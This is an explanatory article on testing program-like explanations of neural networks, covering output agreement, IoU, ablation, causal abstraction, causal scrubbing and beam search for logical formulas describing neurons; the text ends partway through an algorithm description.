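# Testing program-like explanations of neural networks

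## What a program-like explanation of a neural network claims

A program-like explanation of a neural network is an executable, discrete description of what the network, or one part of it, computes. It may be a logical formula, a state machine or a few lines of Python. Such explanations belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but nobody writes the procedure that turns its inputs into outputs. That procedure is in the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good. A researcher proposes a program when they claim, for example, that part of a language model finds the previous copy of the current word and repeats what followed it. The program can be judged on its faithfulness, the degree to which it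 matches the computation the network performs, and its completeness, the share of the network's behaviour, inputs or components that it accounts for.

### Inside the network

A network computes in layers. The small one that serves as the running example in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) is a chain of three functions:

$$X \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} H_1 \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} H_2 \xrightarrow{\;f_3\;} Y$$

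The input $X$ is on the left and the output $Y$ is on the right. In between, the network computes $H_1$ and $H_2$, which are lists of numbers called activations. The activations depend on the input, while the weights inside $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ stay fixed after training. The computation is deterministic, so anyone who has the weights can read every activation exactly, or overwrite one and run the rest of the computation from there.

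Large language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, its embedding. The embedding starts the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each token position that later layers read from and add to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the stream to a shared memory. Because the layers only add to it, researchers can examine what a single component contributed.

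Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream at each position by learned matrices to get a query vector and a key vector. With the queries stacked into a matrix $Q$ and the keys into a matrix $K$, it computes

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The entry of $QK^{\top}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, a score of how well they match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, keeps the scores from getting too large. Softmax exponentiates every score in a row and divides by the row's total, so each row of $A$ holds positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In models that predict the next token, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.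 The head then copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds it to the stream.

Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". An induction head then puts its weight on "Sally", the token that followed the earlier "Aunt", and so makes "Sally" a likely next word. It can do this because an earlier layer has written into the stream, at each position, which token came before.

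Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) sit between the attention layers and work on each position separately. An MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (such as setting negative values to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into logits, one score for every possible next token.

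A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, because networks pack more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Many therefore look for directions, which are vectors in activation space along which a network may encode a piece of information. The dot product of an activation with such a vector measures how strongly the information is present. Several directions together span a subspace. Finding a direction shows where some information lies but not what the network does with it, which a program is supposed to explain.

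### Same outputs, same steps, same response to intervention

Someone who offers a program as an explanation may be making any of three claims, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest is that program and network give the same outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this behavioural faithfulness. It is compatible with the network working in an entirely different way, as a case in the essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* makes plain. The task is addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. There are only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so a table with 12,769 entries solves the task perfectly. A small transformer that Nanda and colleagues took apart in 2023 does something else. It places each number $n$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi kn/113$, for a few frequencies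 $k$, and combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs $a$ and $b$ by trigonometric identities. The logit it gives to a candidate answer $c$ depends on

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

which reaches its maximum when $c$ is the right answer. For wrong answers the cosines at different frequencies largely cancel. Table and trigonometry agree on every input there is, and no comparison of outputs will tell them apart.

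A stronger claim is that the program's steps match the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanatory faithfulness. It requires that, over a stated distribution of inputs, the intermediate values the explanation gives for each layer closely match the network's activations at that layer. The lookup table fails this requirement because nothing in it corresponds to the circle. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. In his terms, explanatory faithfulness is a claim about the algorithm. A neural network's machinery is already known, since it is matrix multiplication and every number in it can be inspected.

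A match that a researcher has only observed can mislead, because an activation may carry a value that the network never uses later. The most demanding claim is therefore that changing an intermediate value in the network would have the same effect as changing it in the program. *Parasite Features* (2026) formulates this claim by representing the program as a graph whose nodes are the inputs, outputs and intermediate variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) requires the program to solve the task in normal operation, then uses interventions to go beyond normal operation.

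Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed program first computes $s = a + b$ and then $s + c$. We run the program on a source input, 4, 5 and 6, and record $s = 9$. We then run it on a base input, 1, 2 and 3, but force $s$ to be 9, so the output is 12 instead of 6. Next we do the same to the network by copying the activations that supposedly stand for $s$ from the source run into the base run and letting the computation finish. If the network also returns 12, and matches the program on many other pairs of inputs, the claim has passed a serious test, because a network that adds $b$ and $c$ first would not be expected to do this. This procedure is called an interchange intervention, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the result as a counterfactual state, one that no ordinary input need produce. To run the test, the researcher must decide which activations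 stand for $s$. *Parasite Features* notes that some definitions allow the information to be latent in the activations, which gives the researcher considerable freedom in making that decision.

Other, cruder interventions set a neuron to zero or swap a group of units for a simpler function. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) replaces a head's attention matrix $A$ with the matrix that a Python program predicts from the text, and measures how much worse the language model becomes. This tests a program for one head but doesn't show how the rest of the model uses that head's output.

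### Why there is no slope to follow

Gradient descent, the method that trains networks, works because a network's output varies smoothly with its weights. A small change to a weight changes the error slightly, and the ratio of the two changes is a slope that training follows downhill. Code has no such slope. If a program puts all of token $i$'s attention on token $i-1$, changing the 1 to a 2 alters nearly every row of the predicted attention matrix. Changing a test in the same program from "$i$ is greater than 0" to "$i$ is at least 1" has no effect, since positions are whole numbers. In both cases, there is no program halfway between the two versions whose score could indicate which direction reduces the error.

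*Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) separates a program's discrete structure from its real-valued parameters. Its example is a short program that recognises when one laboratory mouse is sniffing another. Roughly, the program answers yes if the mice are close together, and otherwise yes if their accelerations differ little. Gradient descent can tune what counts as close, but choosing to test distance first, or to use an if-then-else at all, requires a search.

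Researchers can partly get around this by keeping all the candidate constructs at each point of the program, giving each a weight, and adjusting the weights by gradient descent. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) applies a related idea to running the program. Its neural interpreter carries a probability distribution over output tokens from step to step, where an ordinary interpreter would commit to one result. This kind of smoothing provides a slope for gradient descent to follow, but it produces a blend of programs rather than a single program, and the best blend may not be close to any single program that works.

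### How the search for a program runs

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that satisfies a specification. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) lists formal rules, input-output pairs, demonstrations and instructions in ordinary language among the possible specifications. When the aim is to explain a network, the specification is the network's recorded behaviour, including its mistakes, so a program that gives the right answer where the network gives a wrong one is a worse explanation.

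Enumeration is the simplest method. The researcher specifies the recorded behaviour and a small programming language with few operations, and the computer goes through the programs that the language allows. Chaudhuri describes two orders for this search. Top-down enumeration starts from a blank and applies the grammar's rules until no blanks remain, while bottom-up enumeration starts from the smallest programs and combines them. Either way, the number of candidates grows fast. With 20 basic conditions joined from left to right by "and" or "or", there are 800 formulas with two conditions, 32,000 with three and 51.2 million with five. The language also limits what the search can find. If the network responds to something the language cannot express, the search will return the closest program it can, and only a poor score will reveal the problem.

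Beam search makes it practical to search for long formulas by dropping most candidates early. It uses the same specification, plus a scoring rule and a beam width. At each length, the computer keeps only the few best-scoring partial programs and extends those. The search can miss combinations whose parts look useless alone. For example, if a neuron is active when exactly one of two conditions holds, neither condition may predict its activity by itself, and the beam can discard both before combining them.

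Counterexample-guided search requires more of the program, which must match the network's behaviour on every input in some bounded set. One procedure proposes a program that fits the examples collected so far, and a second, often a logical solver, looks for an input on which the program and the network disagree. The search adds any such input to the examples and repeats both steps until no disagreement remains.

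Symbolic regression takes a table of values as its specification and searches for the simplest formula that reproduces those values. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) apply it to small networks in *Opening the AI black box*.

In the newest approach, a language model proposes the programs. Hayes and colleagues give it a written summary of an attention head's strongest attention weights on example sentences, together with instructions for the form of the answer. The language model writes Python functions, and the researchers score each one against the head's real attention and send the best back once for revision. The candidates can be almost any program Python can express, which is far too many to enumerate. The search is feasible because the language model tends to write plausible code, but this also biases the search towards patterns that people have already described.

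### Why researchers want code

Much automated interpretability work describes a model component in one sentence, such as "this neuron responds to legal language" or "this head attends to the subject of the verb." Hayes and colleagues object that such descriptions are ambiguous and that nobody can insert them into a model. A function that predicts a head's attention has to return a number for every pair of tokens, even for a sentence with two verbs or none. A researcher can run the function on new text and replace the head's output with the function's. One clear disagreement refutes the claim that the function and the head are equal, and the size of the disagreement over many inputs measures how inaccurate the function is.

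Prose labels have a poor record on new data. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT and found a convincing pattern. On a different dataset, the neuron responded most to sentences of another kind. A program fitted to the first dataset might have failed too, but it would have made definite predictions about the second. An executable explanation can still be unintelligible, however. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file compresses data without helping anyone understand it, and a thousand lines of opaque code would not help either.

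### Whether there is a short program to find

All of this effort assumes that the network contains something program-like. *Deep learning as program synthesis* argues that it often does, taking "program" to mean a composition of simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. Its cleanest example is the modular-addition network. A more realistic one is the image classifier InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues traced a car detector back to detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, and found that many later detectors share the same early edge detectors. The essay also argues indirectly from generalisation. The same architecture that learns to classify new photographs correctly can also memorise a training set with random labels. Its capacity is the same in both cases, so the difference in generalisation must come from the data. A compact rule that exists for real photographs but not for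 random labels would explain it. This argument is suggestive, but a network could exploit regularities in the data without computing in steps a person could write down.

The essay concedes that clean results are very rare. In defence, it cites an experiment on a microprocessor that runs Atari games. Neuroscientists' methods, applied to single transistors, fail to reveal how the chip works, although it undeniably executes programs. The experiment shows that a failed search does not prove there is no program to find, but it is not evidence that there is one, and the same defence would excuse any number of failures. The essay also raises a difficulty for its own side. A continuous path through the space of weights can connect a network that runs one program to a network that runs another, and no point on the path marks the change. For a network somewhere in the middle, "Which program does it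 run?" may have only an approximate answer.

AI Frontiers argues the opposite. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fits in about a kilobyte. If such a short description captured the model's behaviour, the model itself could presumably be far smaller. Compression also discards the many rare, odd cases, where failures are most likely to be dangerous. This is a strong argument against explaining a whole language model with a short program. It is weaker against a program for one head or one narrow task, which need not include everything the model has stored, but the point about odd cases still applies.

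Michaud and colleagues convert small networks into Python by way of discrete states. Their method failed on tasks such as reporting the most frequent number so far, because the networks tracked the answer with continuous values. This rules out only program-like explanations built from whole numbers and bits, since a program can also contain continuous variables.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the underlying assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to a network's behaviour; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. The two authors do not argue that either form is true, but they consider the weak form essential to the field. How much humans can understand has to be measured, and early results are mixed. In Hayes and colleagues' study, a substantial fraction of attention heads overlapped by less than 60% with the best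 program found for them.

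## How faithfulness and completeness are tested

The weaker tests of a program-like explanation only record what the network does, while the stronger ones also interfere with it.

### Comparing what the network does anyway

The most basic test is output agreement. For a network $N$, a program $P$ and inputs $x$ drawn from a distribution $D$, it is

$$\text{agreement} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[P(x) = N(x)\right]$$

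A lookup table for modular addition scores a perfect 1 here, and rival explanations are easy to find for other tasks too. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the sequence 1 to 10, forwards or backwards. Two count, relying on the fact that a list of ten with a missing number must contain a repeat. Sun and Toneva built each procedure into a transformer and made 100 variants of each. All 600 models scored above 96%, so we can't tell from high agreement on this task whether a network sorts.

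Intersection over union (IoU) looks inside the network, at the activity of one component. For a neuron that is either active or silent, let $S_N$ be the inputs on which it is active and $S_P$ the inputs on which the program predicts activity:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_N \cap S_P|}{|S_N \cup S_P|}$$

If the neuron is active on 40 inputs, the program predicts activity on 50, and 30 inputs are in both groups, the IoU is 30/60, or 0.5. The formula excludes inputs where the neuron is inactive and the program predicts inactivity, because many neurons are rarely active. For a neuron active on 1% of inputs, a program that always predicted inactivity would be 99% accurate but have an IoU of 0.

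Attention weights are fractions, so Hayes and colleagues use a weighted version to compare a head's real attention matrix $A$ with the predicted matrix $\hat{A}$:

$$\text{IoU}(A,\hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

When all entries are 0 or 1, this formula is the same as the binary one. Suppose one row of real weights is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0. The minimums add up to 0.7 and the maximums to 1.3, so the IoU is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. This is lower than the 70% of the weight that overlaps because the formula counts the misplaced 30% twice, once as excess and once as a shortfall. If every row sums to 1 and a share $s$ of the weight overlaps, the IoU is $s/(2-s)$, so an IoU of 0.6 means that 75% of the weight overlaps.

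A component can have a high IoU even if it hardly matters. For example, many heads put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text. A one-line program matches these heads well, but removing them may barely change the model's output. IoU also can't distinguish between two conditions that coincide in the sampled data.

### Removing a part, or putting the program in its place

Ablation measures whether anything depends on a component. The researcher removes the component's contribution and records the change in the network's loss $L$, a number that grows as its predictions get worse:

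$$\Delta_{\text{ablation}} = \mathbb{E}\left[L(N \text{ without } C)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(N)\right]$$

In their work on modular addition, Nanda and Lieberum removed the frequencies named in their explanation, and the loss rose steeply. Removing random other frequencies had no effect. Redwood Research's proposal *Causal Scrubbing* cites this experiment as typical of the field and then discusses what "removing" should mean. One can set the activation to zero, set it to its average over the dataset, or replace it with its value on another, randomly chosen input (resampling).

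Redwood Research prefers resampling because the claim being tested is usually that a component carries no relevant information, not that the network would work without it. Zeros and averages can also put the network into states that never occur in normal operation. For example, the modular-addition network represents numbers as points on a circle. Resampling replaces one point with another on the circle, but averaging points spread around the circle gives its centre, which represents no number.

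Any method of ablation shows that the network uses a component, but not what the component computes. Removing a component can also have little effect even when the network uses it. If two components hold the same information, removing either one may change nothing because the other remains.

A replacement test puts the program's output in the component's place instead:

$$\Delta_{\text{replacement}} = \mathbb{E}\left[L(N \text{ with } C \leftarrow P(x))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(N)\right]$$

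This number means little without a comparison. Hayes and colleagues made two, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. In the first, they gave heads programs of the wrong type, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. In the second, they deleted the heads outright, which did much less harm and is therefore a harder standard to beat. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the fitted programs raised perplexity less than deletion did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, programs and deletion were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. For those heads, the test gives little reason to prefer the program to the explanation that the head does nothing.

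### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction gives a precise form to the claim that program and network respond alike to interventions.

The researcher first writes the program as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. Next comes an alignment map, which says which part of the network's activations stands for each variable and how to translate activations into the variable's values. The map also pairs up interventions: forcing a variable to a value in the program corresponds to overwriting the matching activations in the network. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if every such pair has matching effects. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition as

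$$\tau\left(N_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\right) = P_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\left(\tau(x)\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the translation and $I \leftarrow i$ sets the activations $I$ to the values $i$. On the left, one intervenes on the network and translates the result. On the right, one translates first and intervenes on the program. The two routes must arrive at the same place for every input and every intervention. Geiger (2025) later expressed activation patching, circuit analysis and many other methods in the same terms.

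Trying every intervention is rarely possible, so researchers run interchange interventions on pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which network and program agree. For a variable $V$,

$$\text{IIA}_V = \frac{1}{|\text{pairs}|}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\left[N_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = P_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

Here $P_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the program's output on the base when $V$ takes its value from the source, and $N_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output after the corresponding swap. The bold 1 is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that each score covers one variable, and that a perfect match requires a score of 1 for every variable.

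### One pair that separates two programs

For example, in the task (a==b)==(c==d), the answer is true when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Program A stores `left = (a==b)` and `right = (c==d)`, then compares them. Program B stores only the final `answer`. The two programs give the same output on every input.

Suppose the two programs are competing explanations of the same group of activations. The group holds `left` according to A and `answer` according to B. The base is (1,1,2,2) and the source is (1,2,3,4).

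| Run | left | right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,1,2,2) | True | True | True |
| Source (1,2,3,4) | False | False | True |
| Program A on the base, with the source's `left` | False | True | **False** |
| Program B on the base, with the source's `answer` | not stored | not stored | **True** |

Both original runs return True, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish A from B. A tester can instead copy the group of activations from the source run into the base run. If the network's output switches to False, B is wrong about these activations. If it stays True, A is wrong about them, although `left` might still be stored elsewhere.

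Not every pair distinguishes A from B. After the swap, A compares the source's `left` with the base's `right`, while B in effect compares the source's `left` with the source's `right`. Their predictions differ only when `right` differs between the two inputs. If c equals d in half of all inputs, `right` differs in half of the pairs. A network that works exactly as B describes will then still score 0.5 when tested against A, so an IIA of 0.5 on this task is no evidence for A.

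Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the same task, with random vectors as the objects, until it made no mistakes. They learned alignment maps by gradient descent and found an IIA as high as 1.00 for program A in the first layer. A rival program that stored only the identity of the first object stayed near 0.5. By the third layer, program A had fallen to about 0.5, so a program's score depends on where in the network it is tested.

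### What an IIA depends on

It depends on the alignment map, for a start. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1, using two hidden values, and outputs True if their sum exceeds 1.8:

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The network is right on all four inputs. The base input is p=0, q=1 and the source input is p=1, q=1. A program that stores p and q separately returns True when p is replaced with its source value. If we align p with $h_1$ and copy $h_1$ from the source, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network returns False. The program fails this test only because the alignment is bad. The hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, replace the first coordinate with the source's and rotate again, the sum is 1.88 and the network returns True.

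A failed swap therefore counts against the program and the alignment map together. A successful swap is weak evidence for the program if the map is unrestricted, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a map can match any network to any program.

The result also depends on how severe the swaps are. In one experiment in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a simplified version of a digit-recognition network kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the original and simplified networks agreed on 99% of tests. When the chance was 50%, they agreed on 69%. The simplification therefore has no single fidelity score, even apart from sampling error, and an IIA reported without a description of the swaps is incomplete.

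### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes the activations that stand for a variable and leaves everything else as it was in the base run. Causal scrubbing also disturbs the rest. The researcher draws the network as a graph of steps, draws the program as another graph, and states which steps correspond. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

1. If a step matters in the program, the algorithm replaces its activation with one from a random input on which the program's variable has the same value. It then does the same for the steps that feed into it.
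2. If a step has no counterpart in the program, its activation comes from any random input.

For program A, this test could use (1,1,2,2) as the reference input. The activations for `left` might come from (5,5,3,7), where the first pair is also equal, those for `right` from (2,9,4,4), and all the others from (8,8,6,1). Each of these three inputs gives False on its own, but if A is correct and complete for this network, the combined activations must give True.

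The score compares the network's average loss before and after. A convenient scale sets the result against $L_{\text{random}}$, the loss when one shuffles the outputs so that they no longer belong to their inputs:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

This test is demanding only when the explanation is detailed. Program B passes perfectly if we align `answer` with the network's own output, and so does the claim that every part of the network matters. Redwood Research suggests starting with such a broad claim and making it more specific while watching the score. Another weakness is that the score is averaged over inputs, so an improvement on some can hide damage on others.

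Scrubbing and IIA both establish which inputs the network treats alike at a given step, but not that it holds the value the program names. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) discusses a network that stores $1/x$ where the program stores $x$, with $x$ always positive. Each value determines the other, so every swap carries the same information in the network as in the program, and the program gets a perfect score under either method.

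### Asking every step to match

Palumbo and colleagues respond with a set of axioms, borrowing from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing ordinary software. They divide the network into $n$ steps, $t_1, \dots, t_n$, and the program into $n$ steps, $h_1, \dots, h_n$. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the activations after step $i$ into the program's values, and $\gamma_i$ translates the program's values back into activations. Here $t_{\le i}$ denotes the first $i$ steps of the network and $t_{>i}$ denotes the rest. Each condition below must hold at every step, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over the inputs.

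- **Prefix equivalence.** Running the program from the start gives the values found in the network: $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$.
- **Component equivalence.** A single program step, given the network's own previous state, gives the network's next state: $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))$.
- **Prefix replaceability.** The network's output survives when the program does the first $i$ steps: $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$.
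- **Component replaceability.** The output survives when the program does only step $i$: $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))))$.

The prefix conditions are needed because small errors add up across steps. If every step is wrong on 1% of inputs, a chain of 100 steps could be wrong on all of them. Palumbo and colleagues tested this by corrupting 1% of the items that a program's first step produced. The error in the component check on the third and final step stayed at 0.4%, but the error in the prefix check rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

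That program explains a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. The network classifies formulas such as "(p or q) and (q or not r)" by whether some choice of true and false values satisfies the whole formula, and it is right 99.76% of the time. According to the explanation, the first layer parses the formula into its ten clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer then check the formula against possible assignments of values. The output is "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

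Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the neurons. In the simple one, a neuron is active if any assignment on a short list satisfies the formula. The detailed one uses a small decision tree for each neuron and can include assignments that switch the neuron off. The detailed description failed to match the full set of 34 neurons on about 18% of formulas, and the simple one on 31%. But when the researchers replaced the network's values with the program's, the final answer changed on 1.3% of formulas with the detailed description and on only 0.3% with the simple one. Testing only the outputs would therefore favor the description that fits the neurons worse.

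These results depend partly on the translations. A neuron counts as active above 0.5, but $\gamma$ sets active neurons to 2. Without this boost, the detailed program changes about a quarter of the answers. The researcher must also decide when two values are equal, because the axioms don't define this. Nanda and colleagues' trigonometric account of modular addition passed all four conditions without an error when intermediate states counted as equal if they had the same later effect. When Palumbo and colleagues instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the second step failed the equivalence conditions completely.

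### How much the program accounts for

A program can pass all of these tests and explain very little of the network. Completeness has at least three possible units. One can count inputs, as the share on which the program applies and holds. One can count components, as the share of heads, neurons or connections that it describes. Or one can measure recovered performance. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* this involves running the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, then copying the activations of the chosen components from the clean run into the corrupted run. With $g$ as a score for the behaviour,

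$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The result can depend heavily on the choice of units. On sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads (2%) recover 96% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", and thirteen heads recover 97%. These percentages cover only the difference between two prompts, so anything the model does in the same way for both, such as predicting that a name should come next, cancels out of the formula.

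Counting replaced components can also mislead, because the order of replacement matters. Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the heads in three models with programs, and perplexity rose by an average of 16% in the best case. They started with the heads that their programs matched best, so the result is weak evidence of how replacing the next quarter would affect perplexity.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give a good example of a faithful account of a small part of a model. They conclude that the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Just before the MLP in layer 18, interventions on the starting month and on the number of months to add both had an IIA above 95%. After that MLP, the two inputs were no longer cleanly separable, and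 the result had appeared. Copying the internal state from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions.

The addition happens in 28 neurons, roughly 0.2% of that one MLP, and Feucht and colleagues tested this explanation on months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. It covers almost nothing else that Llama-3.1-8B does, so it is a very incomplete account of the model, but that doesn't make it less faithful. Within the task, the explanation also covers more inputs for some steps than for others. On questions about months that the model got wrong, it had still computed the right sum in 63% of the interventions, so the addition step holds for many inputs on which the conversion to a month fails.

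## Searching for logical formulas that describe single neurons

Logical formulas are among the simplest program-like explanations. For example, "(water or river) and not blue" describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to water that isn't blue. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced the search for such formulas and treated it as a program synthesis problem. An earlier method, Network Dissection, gave each neuron the single concept that fitted it best. Formulas can also describe neurons that a single concept fits badly, such as those that respond to several unrelated things or only to some instances of a concept.

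### From activations to a formula

Mu and Andreas studied ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and corridors. Each of the 512 neurons in the layer they examined produces a coarse grid of activations, with one number for each region of the image. They stretched this grid to the size of the image and marked the pixels where the neuron's activation was in its top 0.5% across the dataset. For the concepts, they used existing labels from people who had outlined 1,105 kinds of objects, parts, colours and scenes in the images. This gives each neuron and each concept a mask, which is a pattern of ones and zeros over the same pixels.

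A formula combines concept masks pixel by pixel, and the search looks for the formula whose mask has the highest IoU with the neuron's. Suppose an image has six pixels and the neuron is active on pixels 1, 2 and 3. "Table" covers pixels 1, 2 and 4, so its IoU is 2/4. "White" covers 1, 2, 5 and 6, so its IoU is 2/5. "Table and white" covers only 1 and 2, so its IoU is 2/3, higher than that of either concept alone.

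Other measures would choose different formulas. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only for pets. The labels "animal" and "pet" score equally well on recall, which is the share of the neuron's activity that a label covers. IoU ranks "pet" higher because it also penalizes "animal" for covering animals that leave the neuron inactive.

### Beam search with a width of ten

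La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, count the possible formulas under two common restrictions: a formula uses each concept at most once, and it adds concepts one at a time from left to right. With $m$ concepts, $c$ connectives and at most $n$ concepts per formula, the number is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} c^{\,k-1}\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}(m-i)$$

For 100 concepts, the three connectives "or", "and" and "and not", and a maximum length of three, this gives

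$$100 + 3\cdot 100\cdot 99 + 9\cdot 100\cdot 99\cdot 98 = 8{,}761{,}600$$

The count includes some duplicates, such as "water or river" and "river or water". Beam search with a width of ten, the width that Mu and Andreas give, scores only a small fraction of these candidates:

1. Score all 100 concepts and keep the ten with the highest IoU.
2. Join each of the ten to each of the 99 other concepts with each connective. Score the resulting 2,970 formulas and keep the best ten.
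3. Join each of these to each of the 98 concepts it does not yet contain. Score the resulting 2,940 formulas and return the best formula found.

That makes 6,010 formulas, or about 0.07% of the total.

When Mu and Andreas allowed formulas of up to ten concepts, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099. For example, Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", but a longer formula that included pitches, courts and baseball fields and excluded football fields raised the IoU from 0.05 to 0.17. The neuron apparently detects sports grounds in general. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

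The fit was still poor. If a formula and a neuron cover equally many pixels, an IoU of 0.099 means they share only about 18% of the pixels each covers. The language might lack the right concepts, or the beam search might have dropped the right formula early. For one neuron, a beam search returned "(table or sink) and white", with an IoU of 0.036. The formula "(white and table) or sink" uses the same three concepts and reaches 0.040, but a beam search can't rearrange concepts it has already joined.

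### Finding the best formula

La Rosa and Gilpin wanted to know how often this happens, which requires knowing the best formula. Broden, a collection of images with 1,198 labelled concepts, allows about 15.4 billion formulas of up to three concepts. At about 0.11 seconds per formula, the speed of ordinary beam search in their tests, scoring them all would take more than 50 years for a single neuron.

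Their algorithm avoids most of this work by calculating limits on a formula's IoU from simple counts. It first divides the labelled pixels into unique pixels, which carry exactly one concept label, and common pixels, which carry several. The IoU of a formula then splits into parts:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{I_U + I_C}{|N| + E_U + E_C}$$

Here $|N|$ is the number of pixels on which the neuron is active. $I$ counts the active pixels that the formula covers, $E$ counts the inactive pixels that it covers by mistake, and the subscripts stand for unique and common.

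Two concepts can never share a unique pixel, so the unique counts of a combined formula are known exactly. "Or" adds the two concepts' counts, "and" reduces them to zero, and "and not" leaves the first concept's count unchanged. Only the common pixels are uncertain. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, of which 40 are unique and 60 common, and two concepts cover the following numbers of pixels:

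| Concept | Active, unique | Active, common | Inactive, unique | Inactive, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Sink | 15 | 20 | 5 | 10 |

"Table or sink" covers exactly 25 active and 25 inactive unique pixels. Depending on how far the two concepts overlap, it also covers 30 to 50 active and 40 to 50 inactive common pixels. Its IoU is therefore between 55/175 (0.31) and 75/165 (0.45). If another formula is certain to reach 0.46, the algorithm can rule out "table or sink" without comparing the masks.

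A third concept might still improve it, so the algorithm also needs a limit for every possible extension. It assumes the best case, in which the added concepts cover as many new active pixels as any concepts in the dataset could, and a later "and" removes all the mistakes. No real extension can do better than that. The search then runs as follows:

1. Calculate the limits for every concept and its possible extensions, and put them on a list.
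2. Take the entry with the highest upper limit. If it can still grow, extend it with every concept and connective and add the results to the list. If it can't, calculate its exact IoU from the masks.
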